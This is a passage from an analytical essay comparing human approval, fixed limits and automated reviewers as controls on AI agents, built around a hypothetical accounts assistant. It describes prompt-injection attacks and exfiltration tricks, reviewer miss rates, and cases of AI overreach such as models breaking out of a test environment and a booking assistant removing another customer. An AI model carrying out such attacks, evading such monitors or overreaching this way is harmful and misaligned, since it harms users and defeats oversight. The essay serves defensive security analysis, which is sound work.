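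Saltzer and Schroeder's principle also allows a program to hold the second key. Seymour Cash was a poor choice to hold the vending shop's second key because it ran on the same model as Claudius, but that objection doesn't apply to a program that runs on a different model. The two-key argument is a reason to prefer a person only to the extent that a person is less likely than a second program to make the same mistakes as the first.

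### People are owed someone who can hear reasons

Many supporters would want a person involved even if the system never made a mistake. Take the loan applicant whom the lender's software refused because it estimated her risk of default at 9.2%. She may have missed several payments while in hospital, and the form has no field for that. A loan officer can listen to her, decide whether it matters and, if he still refuses, tell her why. If he was careless, his employer can discipline him.

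The argument is that a person whose interests a decision seriously affects is entitled to give her reasons to whoever makes it, to get reasons back, and to hold someone to account. Software cannot be held to account, so a person must decide. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, describe similar arguments in the debate over autonomous weapons. Some participants, including the Holy See, hold that it is wrong in principle for a machine to control a person's life or death, however advanced the machine is. Others fear a responsibility gap, in which a machine does something terrible and nobody can fairly be blamed for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that human control and accountability matter wherever basic rights such as life, freedom and privacy are at stake, including in transport and healthcare.

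A language model can read the applicant's explanation and write a fluent reply. That weakens the claim that only a person can take her reasons into account, but nobody can discipline a model or make it pay compensation.

It is less clear that accountability requires prior approval. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* for what they call strict moral answerability. The person who deploys an agent owes the people it affects an explanation even if she was not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions before it acted. She can owe this even if she did not approve the particular act. If an agent refuses someone a loan, a loan officer who hears the appeal the next day and can grant the loan may give the applicant everything she is owed. The argument from accountability supports prior approval mainly where an appeal would come too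 late to help.

### What the Five Eyes agencies advise

Governments have turned some of this reasoning into practical advice. On 1 May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with five partner agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

The agencies want organisations to require a person's approval before an agent carries out a high-impact action. They recommend approval steps wherever an error would have serious consequences, such as when resetting a system, sending data out of a network or deleting critical records. If an agent asks to delete logs, the request should wait in quarantine until a person has reviewed it. Organisations should classify each action by its potential impact, its likelihood and whether they can reverse it. The agencies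 suggest approval by several agents when the stakes are moderate, and by both several agents and a person when the stakes are high.

System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval, because an attacker who can mislead an agent about a payment can also mislead it about whether the payment needs approval. The agencies want agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person in addition to following the approval steps that people have set.

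The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Rules for high-impact actions are still needed because an agent can move into riskier work during a task, and the agencies want controls that prevent it from doing so by itself. They are cautious partly because evaluation results can change with small differences in wording and existing tests capture only part of real conditions, which they say makes it nearly impossible to validate agents' security reliably. Excessive privileges, unexpected behaviour and gaps in accountability can also combine in ways that are hard to predict. Until methods and standards improve, the agencies advise organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

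One of the agencies' hypothetical scenarios closely resembles the accounts assistant. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only at installation. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. The agencies use the scenario to argue for least privilege as much as for human approval. They want human control to be one of several overlapping defences, which include a second agent that checks tasks against policy.

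According to IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence*, the March 2026 edition of the ASD's security manual already required boards or executive committees to ensure that AI is controllable and that people supervise it. Two incidents that summer led the ASD to repeat the advice.

During a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where AI developers share their work. OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity. In its response on 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) called human oversight "a critical safeguard" and told organisations to set approval points for higher-risk activities. However, an approval step can hold back only the actions that pass through it, and the models reached the internet partly through a previously unknown flaw in other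 software.

The notice of 11 August concerned an AI assistant that was booking gym classes. ABC News had reported that it reserved classes outside the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list, then could not undo the removal. Nobody had manipulated the assistant, so this was overreach. The Australian Signals Directorate recommended that individuals keep a human in the loop, particularly when an agent deals with other people or outside services. That would have helped only if the user had refused to take the other customer's place, since the user stood to gain from approving the removal and the other customer had no say in it.

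### How much control to give up

Approval steps apply to particular actions, but people also give up control when they design a system. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face, 2025) distinguishes five levels of agent by what the model controls. At the first level, the model only produces output. At the second, it chooses between paths that a programmer wrote, and at the third, it chooses a tool and fills in the details. At the fourth, a multi-step agent such as the accounts assistant decides which functions to run, when and how, while people decide what functions exist. At the fifth, the model writes new code and runs it.

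Mitchell and colleagues examined how the benefits and risks of agents change as autonomy increases, using 14 values that include accuracy, efficiency, privacy and safety. They found that more autonomous agents can be more helpful, but that risks to privacy, safety and security also grow. At levels of autonomy up to the multi-step agent, developers control what code the system can reach, so they can, for example, block communication with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can open a breach that they did not foresee. One harm can also lead to others, as when an attacker hijacks an agent, steals confidential information, and uses it to damage the user's finances and find more victims. Misplaced trust makes these harms worse, and people are more likely to misplace their trust in a system that is right most of the time.

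This argument rests on published claims and examples, and it does not measure how steeply risk rises from one level to the next. Some of the background has also changed since early 2025, when Mitchell and colleagues wrote that technology companies had refrained from releasing agents that make purchases autonomously. The web page that Zscaler found in 2026 was written for agents that can pay.

Mitchell and colleagues' conclusion is narrower than a call for firm human control. They oppose systems that can write and execute their own code "beyond predefined constraints", but accept semi-autonomous ones in which people keep some control. Their position would allow the accounts assistant whether or not a clerk approved each payment. How much it rules out depends on what counts as a constraint, since programming agents routinely write and run code within limits set by a person. They acknowledge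 that some researchers think artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with broad human-like abilities, would have to be fully autonomous, and that it might help with problems such as hunger and climate change. They answer that people should keep some control over such a system too.

Their main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. Bomber crews ran to their stations, and command posts prepared for war. People then compared different warning systems and discovered the error. The example supports the two-key argument particularly well because people had other evidence to check the alarm against.

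### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out two conditions that a system must meet to be under meaningful human control. They call the first tracking. The system has to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons or facts did. They adapt this from the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. For the accounts assistant, let *P* be the statement that a bank account belongs to the timber merchant. The assistant tracks *P* if both of these hold across a sufficient range of circumstances:

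- If *P* were false, the assistant would not pay into the account.
- If *P* were true and the payment were due, it would pay.

A good record does not prove that a system meets this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed good at telling wolves from huskies. Most of its wolf pictures had snow in the background, and it was detecting the snow, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Similarly, an assistant that has paid a thousand genuine invoices may have been relying on the sender's name, which happened to be genuine every time.

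Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world. The same person must understand that others may justifiably hold her responsible for those effects. Even a firm with conscientious staff can fail this test. The developer may know that forged emails can mislead the assistant, but assume that the finance manager is responsible for how the firm uses it. The finance manager may accept responsibility but not know about the emails. Neither has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility that would lead her to address the problem.

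Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. Some critics of autonomous weapons, including Peter Asaro, insist that a human operator must decide on every attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree. They argue that a person can control an outcome from a distance through planning and design, though they doubt that existing military procedures are good enough for this. They suggest that separate lanes could keep a self-driving car under control even if it cannot deal safely with cyclists. A list of approved payees does something similar for the accounts assistant.

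Baum and colleagues argue that requiring approval for every action would defeat the purpose of having an agent. They imagine a professor whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. Over a week it declines a series of meetings, each for a good reason, but most of them are with her students. She would object to the pattern, though she might well have approved each refusal. Baum and colleagues want her to set out the agent's purposes, its limits, the values it should respect and when it must consult her, and to revise these after inspecting what it did. She could still reserve some decisions for her own approval. Their argument counts against requiring approval for everything, which few supporters of firm control want, since their rule covers only consequential decisions. But that rule can miss decisions that look inconsequential individually and matter only in combination.

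### When the approver can be deceived too

People also fall for forged documents and false claims of authority, and some attackers target the approver as well as the system. Critics say an approval step therefore only moves the weakness from the machine to the person.

This most weakens the argument about unforeseen inputs, because nobody can list the inputs that will mislead a clerk either. If that disqualifies the assistant from making the final decision, it disqualifies the clerk too. The argument then supports only the two-key principle, that neither should make an irreversible decision alone.

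The two-key argument still holds because it already assumes that either key-holder may fail. It requires only a reasonable chance that the clerk will reject what the assistant has wrongly accepted. How often reviewers do this is a question for experiments. The argument about copies also holds, though less strongly. Clerks at different firms still differ from each other, and an attacker still cannot practise on them in private, but they become more alike if they all rely on the same product's summary.

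Accountability is a reason to require a person's authorisation regardless of error rates. Loan officers can be gullible or biased, but an applicant still has a claim to one who can explain the refusal and answer for it. This reason covers fewer cases, though, because it applies strongly to loans and jobs but hardly at all to routine purchases such as printer paper.

All of these replies assume that the approver might refuse. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* points out that involving a person guarantees little when a system works at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities. According to *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, a common requirement in automated warfare is only that an operator be somewhere in the chain of decisions, even if he has little information, little time and a display that steers him towards one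 answer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote a description of the extreme case, "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on".

Their tracking condition can also be used to test whether the clerk approving a payment would have rejected it if the account number had been wrong. A clerk who approves everything would not have, so her approval is no evidence that the payment is sound. To pass the test, she needs to see the account number from the firm's own records beside the one in the payment call, with enough time to compare them. She also needs the authority to refuse the payment without asking permission, and a refused payment must stay blocked.

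Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that some of the responsibility for this comes before approval. Operators should check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, as a pilot should before a flight, and designers should not make that check unduly difficult. A clerk who finds that she has two seconds for each payment should therefore object to this before she approves any. If the firm ignores her, it can blame her for bad payments, but her approval probably won't reduce their number.

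## The case for fixed limits and automated review instead of approvals

In everyday practice, the person approving payments may be more like a clerk with two seconds for each one than the careful approver that supporters of firm human control imagine. Among critics who suspect this, many security engineers prefer fixed limits because they assume that someone will eventually deceive the assistant, while some AI developers prefer an automated reviewer. Both groups keep some role for people, but they disagree about how far to trust a model's judgement.

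### Least privilege

In 1975, alongside their two-key principle, Saltzer and Schroeder recommended least privilege, which means giving every program and every user only the access needed for the job. This helps against manipulation because it still works after an AI system has been manipulated. If the accounts assistant has no tool for sending attachments, a hidden instruction may cause it to try to forward the supplier list, but the application has no code to do so and the list isn't sent.

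The firm would apply the principle tool by tool. The assistant needs to read the invoices mailbox but not the directors' mail, and to look up suppliers' bank details but not change them. It has to make payments, but only from one account, to payees in the supplier record, and up to a daily total. If it needs to query an invoice, its email tool can send short replies to addresses on file. The firm can build these limits into ordinary code or the bank's settings, where text in an email cannot alter them.

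Giving the assistant its own login does not achieve this. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorised to do there. The bank will accept the assistant's login whether the payment is to the timber merchant or to a stranger.

The access an agent needs also changes from task to task. When the clerk asks which invoices are overdue, the assistant doesn't need permission to make payments. Software can narrow the permissions for each task, but it has to predict what the task will require. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) compared two models at this. RoBERTa-large, a small model trained for the purpose, removed at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks. Claude Haiku, a general-purpose model working from a few examples, did so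 in 11%, but it removed less of the risk. If a firm enforced the narrower permissions, those tasks would fail until somebody restored the missing ones.

Many of the rules that people want an agent to follow cannot become fixed limits. Programmers often write security rules into a text file that Claude Code reads as part of its instructions. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared these rules with the product's built-in controls, which can block particular commands, file locations and web domains. An automated classifier estimated that the controls covered 16.6% of the rules, and a hand-labelled sample suggests that even this is too high. For example, no control could enforce a rule against saving passwords with shared code, because the controls do not inspect content. The accounts department could likewise easily program "pay only accounts in the supplier record", but would struggle to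 program "don't pay an invoice that looks odd".

### Capabilities that are dangerous in combination

Even if a firm cannot list every bad action, it can avoid giving an agent the combinations of access that make the worst ones possible. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three can read a planted instruction, collect the data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, even if the model obeys the instruction.

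Willison is deeply suspicious of products marketed as able to detect planted instructions. Vendors typically advertise that these products catch about 95% of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security because attackers will keep looking until they find the other 5%.

The accounts assistant has the whole trifecta, since it holds supplier records, reads strangers' emails and can send email. The firm bought it to work with private records and incoming invoices, so the outgoing channel is the easiest to restrict. OpenAI did this for ChatGPT in June 2026 with an optional setting called Lockdown Mode, which limits the network requests that could carry data to an attacker. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison welcomes the setting because it does not rely on another AI system's judgement. But planted instructions can still distort ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI's head of security,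 Dane Stuckey, said that the mode sacrifices some functions and is not meant for everyone.

Fixed limits can also have loopholes. Anthropic's Claude chat assistant could open only web addresses that the user had typed or that its search tool had returned, which should have prevented it from sending private data out inside a made-up address. But the rule made an exception for links on pages Claude had already opened. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul built a site whose links could spell out a user's details as Claude followed them in sequence, and so extracted the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic removed the exception. The case also supports fixed limits, because engineers could find the exact exception at fault and close that route for good, which they cannot do with a model's tendency to be misled by strangers.

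Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the trifecta to harm other than theft. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse planted instructions, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

The accounts assistant has all three when it reads a stranger's invoice and then pays through the firm's bank. A diverted payment leaks no data, so the trifecta does not cover it, but Meta's rule does. The firm could keep B and C and give up A by letting the assistant read only emails from suppliers on file, with ordinary mail software checking the sender. Or it could keep A and B and restrict C by allowing payments only to accounts on record. If a job needs all three, Meta calls for a person to approve the actions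 or for "another reliable means of validation".

Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and concedes that a design can satisfy it and still fail, for example when a user confirms a warning without reading it. The rule is also rather coarse because it applies to whole sessions. A firm might have one session read emailed invoices and fill in a form, and another pay from the form without seeing the emails. But if the account number on the form came from a stranger's email, the stranger still chooses where the money goes.

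### Separating the plan from the data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) presents CaMeL, which deals with this problem by tracking where each piece of data came from. CaMeL develops Willison's earlier idea of dividing an agent's work between two models, one that plans and never reads untrusted text and another that reads untrusted text but has no tools.

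Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how the system turns a request into a program. Suppose the clerk asks the accounts assistant to pay the invoice that the timber merchant sent this week. The planning model sees her request and a description of the tools, but none of the emails. It writes something like this:

```
email   = find_email(sender="timber merchant", since="Monday")
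amount  = ask_reading_model("Find the total due", email)
account = supplier_record("timber merchant").account
pay(account, amount)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program one line at a time. It fetches the email, stores it without showing it to the planning model, and passes it to the reading model, which has to return a number. It then gets the account from the supplier record and prepares the payment.

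A hidden instruction to forward the supplier list can now do very little. The reading model may try to follow it, but that model cannot call tools, and the planning model never receives its output. The program has no line that sends an email, and nothing in the invoice can add one. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a planted instruction in this design can alter only the value of a variable.

That could still be a valuable thing to alter. If the planning model had written a program that took the account number from the email, a criminal could supply his own. Willison's original design had this weakness, as Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out. CaMeL therefore attaches labels to every value, recording where it came from and who may see it. Write *S*(*v*) for the set of sources behind a value *v*. When the program computes *v* from two other values, *x* and *y*, the interpreter combines their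 sources:

*S*(*v*) = *S*(*x*) ∪ *S*(*y*).

The firm can then set a rule that the application makes a payment only if

*S*(account) ⊆ {clerk's request, supplier record}.

The rule requires the account number, and any data used to produce it, to come from the clerk or the firm's own records. The interpreter checks only the data's labels, so a number from an email fails however convincing the email is. The interpreter can then block the payment or ask the clerk. A similar rule can stop the assistant from sending the supplier list to anyone who lacks permission to read it.

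The labels should also help against the false-data attacks of Choi and colleagues, in which the body of one email imitates a second email from a trusted sender. The reading model might still mistake the one email for two, but the interpreter attaches the stranger's label before any model reads the text, so everything the reading model extracts will carry that label.

The amount, however, has to come from the invoice, so a rule that rejected every value from an email would stop the assistant from paying anybody. The firm can require the amount to match the purchase order, but someone has to think of that rule, write it and keep it up to date. Willison worries about this burden. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge it too, and say that attacks of this kind are not fully solved and that users may tire of the system's questions.

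### What the separation costs

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated office, banking and travel tasks. CaMeL completed 77% of them with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, which seems a small drop in exchange for a strong guarantee.

CaMeL's drawbacks were far greater with weaker models. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested it on 15 open models, most of them small enough to run on a firm's own computers. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, but when there was no attack, the agents completed 24.9% of tasks with CaMeL and 59.4% without it. They also processed about 94,000 tokens per task with CaMeL, up from 28,000. Much of the trouble was that the models could not write working programs, and one failed to produce a usable program in 68% of its runs. A firm with a strong commercial model should therefore expect results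 closer to the original ones, though probably not identical.

Other systems have the agent's own model write the permissions that software then enforces, so the protection depends on how well the model writes them. Xu and colleagues tested one of these systems, Progent, and attacks succeeded against 14 of the 15 models, 676 times in all. The software enforced the permissions as intended, but the models had written permissions that allowed the attacks. Larger models in the study did no better.

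CapLite uses ordinary code to derive the limits from the tool descriptions. It commits to a list of actions before reading any outside text, and every payee and amount must appear in the user's request. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded, and it used only about 17,000 tokens per task, but it completed 28.1% of tasks when there was no attack. If a payee or an amount appears only in something the agent has read, CapLite asks the user to confirm it. A clerk who says "pay whatever falls due this week" names no payee or amount, so she would have to confirm every payment. A limit strict enough to rule out manipulation can thus bring back the case-by-case approval it was meant to replace.

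Planning in advance also removes some of the flexibility that makes agents attractive. If a supplier emails to say that a delivery was short and explains how to correct the order, the right next step depends on that email, which CaMeL's planning model is not allowed to read. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that most published defences could not support such tasks, and that 33 of the 41 it reviewed added computing overhead.

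CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent and can fail when agents delegate tasks to each other. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) set up three agents that each ran CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, one sent messages, and one coordinated the other two. The coordinator included a summary of the database in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. An instruction planted in the database therefore reached a planning model as trusted text, and the messaging agent emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

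Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In their wider tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran it alone, and 0.0% with the fix. The fix made agents less useful, but the loss was smaller with more capable models.

### Treating the model as untrusted

In CaMeL, a model writes the plan. A stricter approach is to assume nothing about the model, let it propose any action, and have a small program decide whether the action may run. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) compared such programs, which they call monitors, with warnings to the model, automated detectors and human approval. They built 13 tasks and 12 tools, and judged every defence by whether an unauthorised action took place.

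Their simplest monitor only checks which tools a task may use. Better ones also check the details of each call, such as the address on an email. The strictest permits the particular actions the user's task needs and prevents confidential data from leaving. Aljumaily and colleagues ran these defences with two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, and attacked each combination 156 times. The table gives their results for the smaller model first.

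| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66%, 86% | 50%, 99% |
| Warning in the model's instructions | 65%, 55% | 59%, 100% |
| Marking of outside text plus a detector | 10%, 0% | 37%, 100% |
| Monitor: list of permitted tools | 42%, 67% | 78%, 99% |
| Monitor: careful checks on details | 9%, 22% | 68%, 95% |
| Monitor: permissions for the task only | 1%, 8% | 71%, 99% |
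| Strictest monitor, marking and detector | 0%, 0% | 44%, 100% |

The strictest monitor blocked nearly all of the attackers' actions that the models proposed, but it did not make the models any harder to fool. They still proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of attacks with the monitor in place. The monitor also stopped the models from breaking rules when there was no attack. Without a defence, the smaller model broke the rules in 40% of ordinary tasks, and blocking those actions raised the share of tasks it completed.

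On the larger model, however, the detector did better than the strictest monitor and blocked no useful work. This counts against the view that fixed limits are always better. Aljumaily and colleagues respond that their attacks were fixed in advance, so nobody had designed one to get past the detector. In their simulations, they had assumed that detectors would fail against a persistent attacker, but the results for the larger model did not support this.

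The monitors varied widely in quality. The list of permitted tools would have allowed 27 of the 33 attack variants, while simple checks on details would have allowed 18, careful checks 6 and the strictest monitor 1. An attacker can often write the same address or file location in several ways, and a hastily written check may recognise only one of them.

Aljumaily and colleagues also simulated a human reviewer who begins by catching 90% of bad actions and gets worse as requests accumulate. Requiring this reviewer's approval for only the most severe actions made no difference behind the strictest monitor, which had already blocked all of them. Requiring approval for less severe actions too, once the agent had read outside text, reduced the average harm done by a fully compromised model from 0.69 to 0.26 on a ten-point scale. With no monitor, severe actions by such a model got past the reviewer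 in every simulated case, because a person who occasionally makes mistakes will eventually approve a bad request if enough arrive. A fixed limit of one request per task cut this failure rate to 17%.

They conclude that a human layer helps only behind fixed rules. That is right for a compromised model but too broad for weaker threats. When an attacker had to persuade the model each time, the simulated reviewer alone reduced success over 25 attempts from 100% to 64%. No real person approved anything in the study, so all of these numbers depend on invented assumptions about how people behave. The monitor's results are also partly guaranteed by the test's design, because the monitor enforced the same list of authorised actions that the test used to identify violations.

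All 14 attacks on the real models that got past the strictest monitor came from one task, in which the agent was allowed to write a report and the attacker got it to write a false one. More checks on addresses, amounts or tools would not have stopped them, because the action was permitted and only the report's content was wrong.

For the accounts assistant, the equivalent is a false but payable invoice. It comes from a supplier on file, quotes a real order and is for the right amount, but the timber never arrived. Aljumaily and colleagues score a false report at only 3 out of 10 for severity, which keeps their average harm low. That average is less reassuring for a firm whose main risk is paying for goods it never received. If the firm followed their advice to have a person review actions the agent takes after reading outside text, the clerk would again have to check almost every payment,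 because almost every payment begins with an email.

### A second model as the reviewer

Automated review is meant to handle judgments that fixed rules cannot express. A reviewing model checks whether the agent's proposed action is safe and fits the user's request. Anthropic introduced a version called auto mode for Claude Code in 2026. By November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode by default, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

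Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code used to ask for approval before running commands or changing files, and that users approved nearly everything. Users could avoid the prompts by running the agent in a sealed environment, which takes effort to maintain and prevents some work, or by turning the checks off. Anthropic wanted a safer option for people who would otherwise turn them off. It also wanted agents to work unattended for longer, which it says increases output.

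Overreach was also a major reason. In one of the company's internal incidents, an agent deleted remote copies of code because it misinterpreted an instruction. A rule against all deletions would have prevented this, but it would also have blocked a lot of legitimate work. A reviewer can consider whether a vague request to tidy up authorised permanent deletion.

Auto mode still uses fixed rules for the easy cases. Reading files needs no review, and neither do edits within the project, which the user can inspect and undo later. Most other actions go through a quick check that errs towards blocking, and anything it flags gets a slower, more careful review. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the product goes back to asking the user for approval.

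The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and the material because planted instructions arrive through it. A separate program scans this material first and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

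This protection has a drawback for the accounts assistant. If the clerk asks it to pay whatever is due, the reviewer sees her request and a payment to a certain account number, but not whether the number came from the supplier record or a stranger's email. Anthropic accepts this loss of information in return for resistance to planted text. CaMeL's labels would tell the reviewer where the number came from without showing it any of the email.

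### How often the reviewer is wrong

In March 2026 the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real overreaching actions that Anthropic had collected from its employees' sessions. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but treated the action as one the user had consented to. For instance, a user might have asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change without agreeing to let it overwrite the history.

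Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later inserted synthetic attacks into records of real programming sessions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved the reviewer, mainly by telling it more about the systems it was protecting. The 7% figure covers both attacks that Apollo had shown to Anthropic and attacks it had withheld. On the withheld attacks, the improved reviewer caught about half of those the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught, so the improvement did not come only from memorising Apollo's examples. Anthropic warns that 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in normal use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

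Another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to manipulate Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. This is weak evidence that the reviewer helps, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is a better test of what a reviewer can add. With OpenAI's own automated reviewer, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 19.03% to 5.83%, which is still about one in seventeen.

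Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business and its customers depend on. Its engineers had earlier written that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" in such cases. The launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, also advised running auto mode in isolated environments, so the company evidently wanted limits in addition to automated review.

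Critics object that the reviewer is itself a model, so attackers can deceive it too. It may also share the agent's blind spots, as the vending shop's AI manager did. Hiding the agent's explanations from the reviewer removes one way to deceive it, but their shared training may still lead both models to consider the same harmful step routine. Willison gives the example of an outside software package whose instructions include an ordinary-looking preparatory step that secretly sends data away. He cannot see how any version of auto mode would prevent this.

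Most of the evidence also comes from the product's seller, Anthropic, which ran the March tests, paid for the Trajectory Labs evaluation, and published Apollo's results in a promotional announcement. The company chose what to measure and compare, but it reported unflattering figures and the independent testers kept some attacks secret from it, so there is no reason to dismiss the results. In August 2026, Willison accepted Anthropic's finding that the reviewer caught far more than typical human approvers, noted that 11% of dangerous commands still got through, and asked for more independent confirmation. He said he would put more effort into running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

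### Where the two views part

Whether a 7% miss rate is acceptable depends mostly on whether anyone is looking for the misses. An overreaching agent is not trying to get past its reviewer. If the reviewer catches 93% of its harmful actions, the firm suffers about 7% of the harm. An attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 7% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

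1 − 0.93^*n*,

which is about 52% after ten attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and the product's limit on repeated blocks makes it harder to continue within one session. But an attacker can send the same invoice to many firms, or a different one each week.

Supporters of fixed limits therefore care about the worst action that remains possible, while supporters of automated review care about how much harm occurs in ordinary use. The accounts assistant shows why both concerns matter. A rule that payments go only to accounts on record costs little to enforce, and no email can override it. A reviewer would be a poor substitute for that rule. But the firm can't write a rule for every way an assistant might misunderstand a request to clear the overdue invoices, and a reviewer might notice that one of the invoices is in dispute.

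The two approaches are easy to combine, with fixed limits applied first and a reviewer judging what they allow. Anthropic already designed auto mode's reviewer never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to outsiders. This is weaker than removing the tool, because a model still has to recognise those actions. Meta is researching whether oversight agents could one day provide the approval that its Rule of Two now usually assigns to a person. The remaining disagreement is over whether a reviewer's good record can ever justify giving an agent access that fixed limits would deny it. Willison would say it can't, but Anthropic's product already depends on such access being justified for much everyday programming.

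Neither approach deals well with the false but payable invoice. The payment breaks no rule, and a reviewer that sees only the clerk's request and the payment has no reason to object. The firm could add a rule that the assistant pays for timber only after someone in the yard has recorded that it arrived. The control would again depend on a person, but one who has seen whether the timber arrived and does not have to judge the invoice.

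## Can systems be made resistant to manipulation?

The accounts assistant needs approval steps, payment caps and automated reviewers largely because outsiders can mislead it. If developers could train away that weakness, the case for firm human control would lose its main premise. A clerk would have no reason to check each payment for signs of manipulation, though a refused loan applicant would still want a person to answer for the decision, and assistants would still exceed their authority.

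Developers have made a lot of progress since 2025 in making AI systems resistant to manipulation. People who accept that still disagree about whether published attack success rates show what a determined attacker could achieve, and about whether systems can ever be made fully resistant.

### A competition with 272,000 attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week public competition run by the security company Gray Swan and sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 models, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

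Each scenario gave an agent an ordinary task, such as checking a mailbox for urgent messages. The participant wrote one piece of the material the agent would read, and tried to make the agent take a particular harmful action, such as marking an email about a contract deadline as read. In most scenarios, the attempt counted only if the agent also did not mention it in its final reply to the user. Software checked the action, and a language model graded the reply.

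Every model failed some of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with attackers succeeding in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts. The rate was 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.8% for Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Opus in 13.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 get about the same score on a hard science exam, yet one was nearly twice as easy to manipulate as the other. Across all the models tested, the link between exam scores and resistance to manipulation was weak and could have been chance. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's resistance depends more on how its developer trained it than on its general ability. Developers therefore can't count on models becoming more resistant as they improve, but they can evidently increase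 resistance by working on it.

Many attacks that worked on one model also worked on others. The organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Those that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, though these percentages are rough because there were only 44 such attacks. Attacks that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5. One template, in which the attacker told the agent that it was inside a simulation, accounted for 63 successes across 21 scenarios and nine models. An attacker could develop a malicious email against the most resistant model they can buy, then send it to firms that use any of the others.

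The competition made attacks easier in some ways than they would be for a stranger emailing an accounts department. Participants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew which tool call to aim for, and the organisers had asked vendors to switch off their filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard the success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They did not test longer exchanges, in which an attacker can respond to what the agent does.

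The concealment rule also lowered the rates. The more resistant models, such as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, took the harmful action in roughly 1% to 3% of cases, but their replies often revealed the attack. Such a reply is some help to a firm whose assistant has marked an email as read, but if the assistant has paid a criminal, the money may already be gone.

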